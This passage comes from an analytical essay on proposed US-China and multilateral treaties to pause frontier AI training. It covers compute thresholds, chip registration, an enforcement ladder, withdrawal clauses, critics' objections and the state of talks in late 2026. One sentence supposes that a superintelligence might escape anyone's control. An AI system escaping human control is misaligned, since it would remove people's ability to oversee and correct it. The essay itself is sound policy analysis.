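- Models that exist when the treaty takes effect may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

The upper limit is a hundredth of New York's threshold, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability.

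Each party would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. An unregistered cluster of 16 chips, running at half their top speed in a low-precision format, would reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about a week and the upper threshold of 10²⁴ in about two years. The draft also bans research into more efficient training, which would erode both limits. Its drafters concede that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

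An Executive Council would run the treaty. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and would need consensus for every new measure.

### Keeping chips from outsiders

Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. They could trade chips fairly freely among themselves, but the council would have to approve each sale of chipmaking machines. The rule for machines is stricter because chips become obsolete within a few years, while a country that joined, built a chip factory and then left could keep making new ones.

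Membership would become the main lawful way to own large numbers of AI chips, giving most countries a strong reason to join. Outsiders could still rent chips in monitored facilities, although members could end that too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause that other countries ignored might last a couple of years.

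### The enforcement ladder

The draft sets out a series of responses to a state that cheats or an outsider that starts a forbidden project. The costs in the table are partly judgments.

| Response | Who has to act | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation, due within five days | Any party | Little, though the question may reveal what its spies know |
| Inspect the site within 24 hours | The United States and China must both agree, and the host must open the door | Exposure of secrets for the host, embarrassment for the accuser if inspectors find nothing |
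| Order more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions | The United States and China together | A quarrel with the accused, which may still refuse |
| Restrict trade, freeze assets and ban visas | Individual governments, above all the accused's main trading partners | Lost sales and retaliation |
| Ask the UN Security Council to act | Nine of its 15 members, with no veto | Concessions to reluctant members |
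| Sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre | Any party with the means | Deaths and retaliation, and possibly nuclear war if the target has nuclear weapons |

The ladder of responses might work as intended against a middle-sized country, but several steps would be unavailable against either of the two leading powers, because the council decides by consensus and the draft makes no exception for a member accused of cheating. If China suspected the United States of a secret training run, the United States could block an inspection and a finding of guilt. China could still ask questions, impose its own sanctions or attack.

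The draft calls its final step "Protective Actions". A government taking such an action would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and could not use it to annex territory or change a regime. The other parties would promise not to treat an action that followed the rules as aggression. Scher and colleagues prefer to spell out the threat because they think a clear one deters better than a vague one.

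The promise is doubtful in law as well as in practice. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The draft relies on the Charter's right of self-defence, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to describe as one. In practice, a nuclear-armed government whose data centre had just been bombed would be unlikely to base its response on the treaty's wording.

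### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues accept that no political will exists for this treaty. They sketch a path towards it, which they call hypothetical:

1. The United States and China declare some uses of AI off limits, including being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They begin tracking chips and sharing information.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce very large training runs in advance.
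3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. They and other states put the full treaty into force.
5. Researchers use the pause to work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and the balance of power.
6. Development resumes under supervision.

The early stages need almost no enforcement, since a government that announces a training run gives up little. They would also give each side a record of the other's honesty before much depended on it. But Scher and colleagues expect verification to become harder as chips spread and algorithms improve, so moving slowly could lead to a treaty that nobody can check.

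Chips would still exist under the treaty, so a state that openly broke it might move too fast for the others to stop. Military data centres might get gentler inspections, which other members could consider unfair. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might decide that ending the treaty and racing was safer than keeping it.

### Leaving lawfully

Many arms treaties let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required six. The United States gave notice under the ABM Treaty in December 2001, saying it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. It left in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, another arms treaty.

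Omitting an exit clause from a treaty makes withdrawal harder but does not prevent it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty without such a clause unless all the parties agree, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can occasionally justify leaving too. But a government that leaves without legal grounds faces only the penalties other states choose to impose, and a government that expects to be trapped may not sign at all.

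North Korea has invoked the exit clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty twice. It gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute with inspectors, and suspended the notice in June, a day before its withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that it had only one day of the notice period left to serve. Other members never agreed on whether this was valid. At a meeting that year, the chairman held on to North Korea's nameplate so that members would not have to decide. Once North Korea had tested a bomb in 2006, the legal question mattered little. The Security Council could still impose sanctions, because its orders bind UN members whatever other treaties they leave. The sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons.

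Scher and colleagues try to make leaving less dangerous. Their draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, it can still be a target of Protective Actions. They know of no earlier treaty that demands so much of a departing state. But a government that leaves to build forbidden models has every reason to keep its chips, so someone would have to take them away.

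Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a looser arrangement. Training would be limited for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for governments to safely relax the limit. The parties would then accept those conditions, extend the limit by two years or let it end. A state could leave the agreement in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

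Because the term is fixed, states do not have to decide now how safe is safe enough, a question on which experts disagree. Finke takes the idea of deferring that question from the ozone treaties, where states first agreed to study the problem and later limited the chemicals. In this case, though, the limit would apply from the start. Because the parties must approve the conditions, the organisation cannot impose rules that they find much too strict or too lax. However, companies could prepare for a known end date and lobby against renewal.

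Finke bases the notice period on the worry that an outsider could suddenly acquire enough chips to compete with the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that could leave within that time would not fall behind. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

The two proposals guard against different dangers. Finke protects members from outsiders, while Scher and colleagues protect the remaining members from the one that leaves. For the second purpose, what happens to the chips matters more than the length of the notice. A country with 100,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in

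10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. If it still had the chips on the last day of its notice, the others would have a month to react.

One solution is for the chips to stop working automatically when a state leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Such hardware would enforce the agreement without a world authority. But each government would have to trust that nobody could trigger the switches by mistake or in a crisis, and the technology is not ready.

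### Why the Security Council cannot help with the strongest

The Security Council's orders bind every UN member, including the Council's five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. But any decision that isn't procedural needs nine votes in favour and none against from a permanent member. A Council member must abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China can therefore each veto sanctions or force against themselves or their friends.

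Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can also block attempts to remove its veto or expel it from the UN. Amending the Charter requires all five permanent members to ratify the change, and expulsion requires a recommendation from the Council, which any of them can veto.

In 1986, after the International Court of Justice ruled that American support for rebels in Nicaragua was illegal, Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance. The United States vetoed the resolution. Russia likewise vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, then condemned the invasion by 141 votes to five, but it could only recommend that Russia withdraw.

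For AI, the UN Security Council could be useful against a small country that both leading powers wanted to stop, though their agreement may not last. Russia voted for sanctions on North Korea in 2006, but in 2024 it used its veto to end the work of the experts who monitored them.

### What could hold the United States and China to a bargain

A bargain between the two governments would have to be self-enforcing. Both would have more reason to keep it if they believed that a superintelligence might escape anyone's control, because each would then fear its own project as well as its rival's. If each feared only its rival, it would have more reason to try to build a superintelligence first.

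The United States and China can also hurt each other economically. Mukherjee describes American control over advanced chip design and Chinese dominance in processing critical minerals in *How the US and China are pursuing policies that may ultimately undermine*. The economists Fabio Natalucci and Alessandro Rebucci compare the result to mutually assured destruction, but warn that the balance is fragile. In late 2026, three days before its previous suspension expired, China again suspended its bans on some mineral exports to the United States but kept the power to restrict them. This mutual vulnerability has so far supported a trade truce. It could support limits on AI only if each government made its supplies to the other conditional on the other keeping those limits.

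Reciprocal suspension would give the two countries a more direct response. If one broke the limit, the other could stop observing it too. The threat to resume training is believable, unlike a threat to release a dangerous model, because a government that feared falling behind would want to resume anyway. If one country cheats, and the other takes two months to notice and another month to restart its own training, the cheat gains a three-month head start. If detection takes a year, the head start is 13 months, which is much more tempting. Quick detection therefore reduces the gain from cheating as well as making a response possible.

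Full suspension would restart the race that both sides wanted to avoid, so the bargain should include smaller steps. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding data about its forces. Both said they would stay within the treaty's limits on warheads. An AI agreement could likewise let one side suspend visits or data exchanges before it abandoned the limit.

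Each country also needs checks that the other cannot veto. Under the draft, both would keep using their own satellites and intelligence services and promise not to interfere with each other's. The treaty's technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered, so neither would depend on an international official's verdict. These checks suit large data centres, but they become unreliable once a dangerous project can fit in an ordinary-looking building.

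### Koonin's objections

Koonin (2026), a physicist and former US energy official, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that no comprehensive treaty can work. He accepts that governments can regulate AI use within their borders, but doubts that they can restrain its development worldwide.

His first reason is that verification is difficult. Like other critics of the comparison with nuclear technology, he points out that AI is software, and he adds that researchers publish the methods for building it. He writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same as weather forecasting, and that a bedroom can serve as a laboratory.

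The bedroom is an exaggeration for now. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. With 15 trillion tokens, Koonin's example needs

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

At the rate used above, 10,000 H100s would finish in 18 days, while 16 would need 31 years. A project that rents the larger number depends on a provider that some government can inspect. The data centre may indeed look from outside like one that forecasts weather, so the draft puts inspectors inside. But Koonin's argument gets stronger with time. If better algorithms cut the requirement sixfold each year, then two years from now 16 chips could produce the same ability in about ten months. He is already right about finished models, which anyone can copy.

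His second reason is self-interest. He argues that countries keep agreements as long as compliance demands little of them, and cites decades of missed climate targets. AI also brings military power, so the temptation to cheat would be greater. He expects democracies to comply visibly and authoritarian states to comply only when they choose to, leaving the democracies worse off.

Koonin's asymmetry would be a flaw in a treaty that relied on good faith, but the American and Soviet arms treaties relied on each side's own checks. The asymmetry is a reason to refuse any limit that cannot be checked in China, but not to refuse all limits. His advice that America should keep its lead also has a drawback, since China is unlikely to accept limits that would make that lead permanent. Koonin notes that his Hoover Institution colleague, the historian Niall Ferguson, reached nearly the opposite conclusion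 and wants a rapid détente with China built on AI arms control.

The third reason is that a country would give up benefits. Restraint on nuclear weapons deprived most people of nothing they wanted, but restraint on AI could mean slower drug development and worse diagnoses. Koonin doubts that any government could resist doctors, farmers and businesses for long. The draft would let people keep using existing models and could exempt medical technology and self-driving cars. This answers part of the objection, but the benefits lost by forgoing better general models would grow every year, and Scher and colleagues envisage a halt lasting decades. Finke's five-year term would be easier to defend to voters.

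Koonin would instead pursue narrow agreements on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, AI-assisted design of biological and chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Governments would probably accept these more easily because they would lose little. But most would be harder to check than a limit on large training runs, since the difference between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one may be in the software. His best model is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which works because buyers must go through a supplier.

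### What the two had agreed by December 2026

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. They formally established the dialogue and the incident channel at a summit in September. The results listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) include a tariff reduction but no limit on AI. President Xi had urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

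Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The understanding did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, which is broader and vaguer, Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

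The two countries therefore had no agreed limit on training, chips or the abilities of models. They had taken some steps in the first two stages of the plan by Scher and colleagues, but had announced no system for reporting large training runs in advance. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His administration had tightened its restrictions on chips for China three days before he met Xi. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

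Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that Chinese experts also think the distrust is too great for bold new rules. These experts expect that if American politicians slow their own developers, the politicians will also try to slow Chinese developers by cutting off their chips. China would then have a strong reason to make its own chips to escape a limit it never agreed to.
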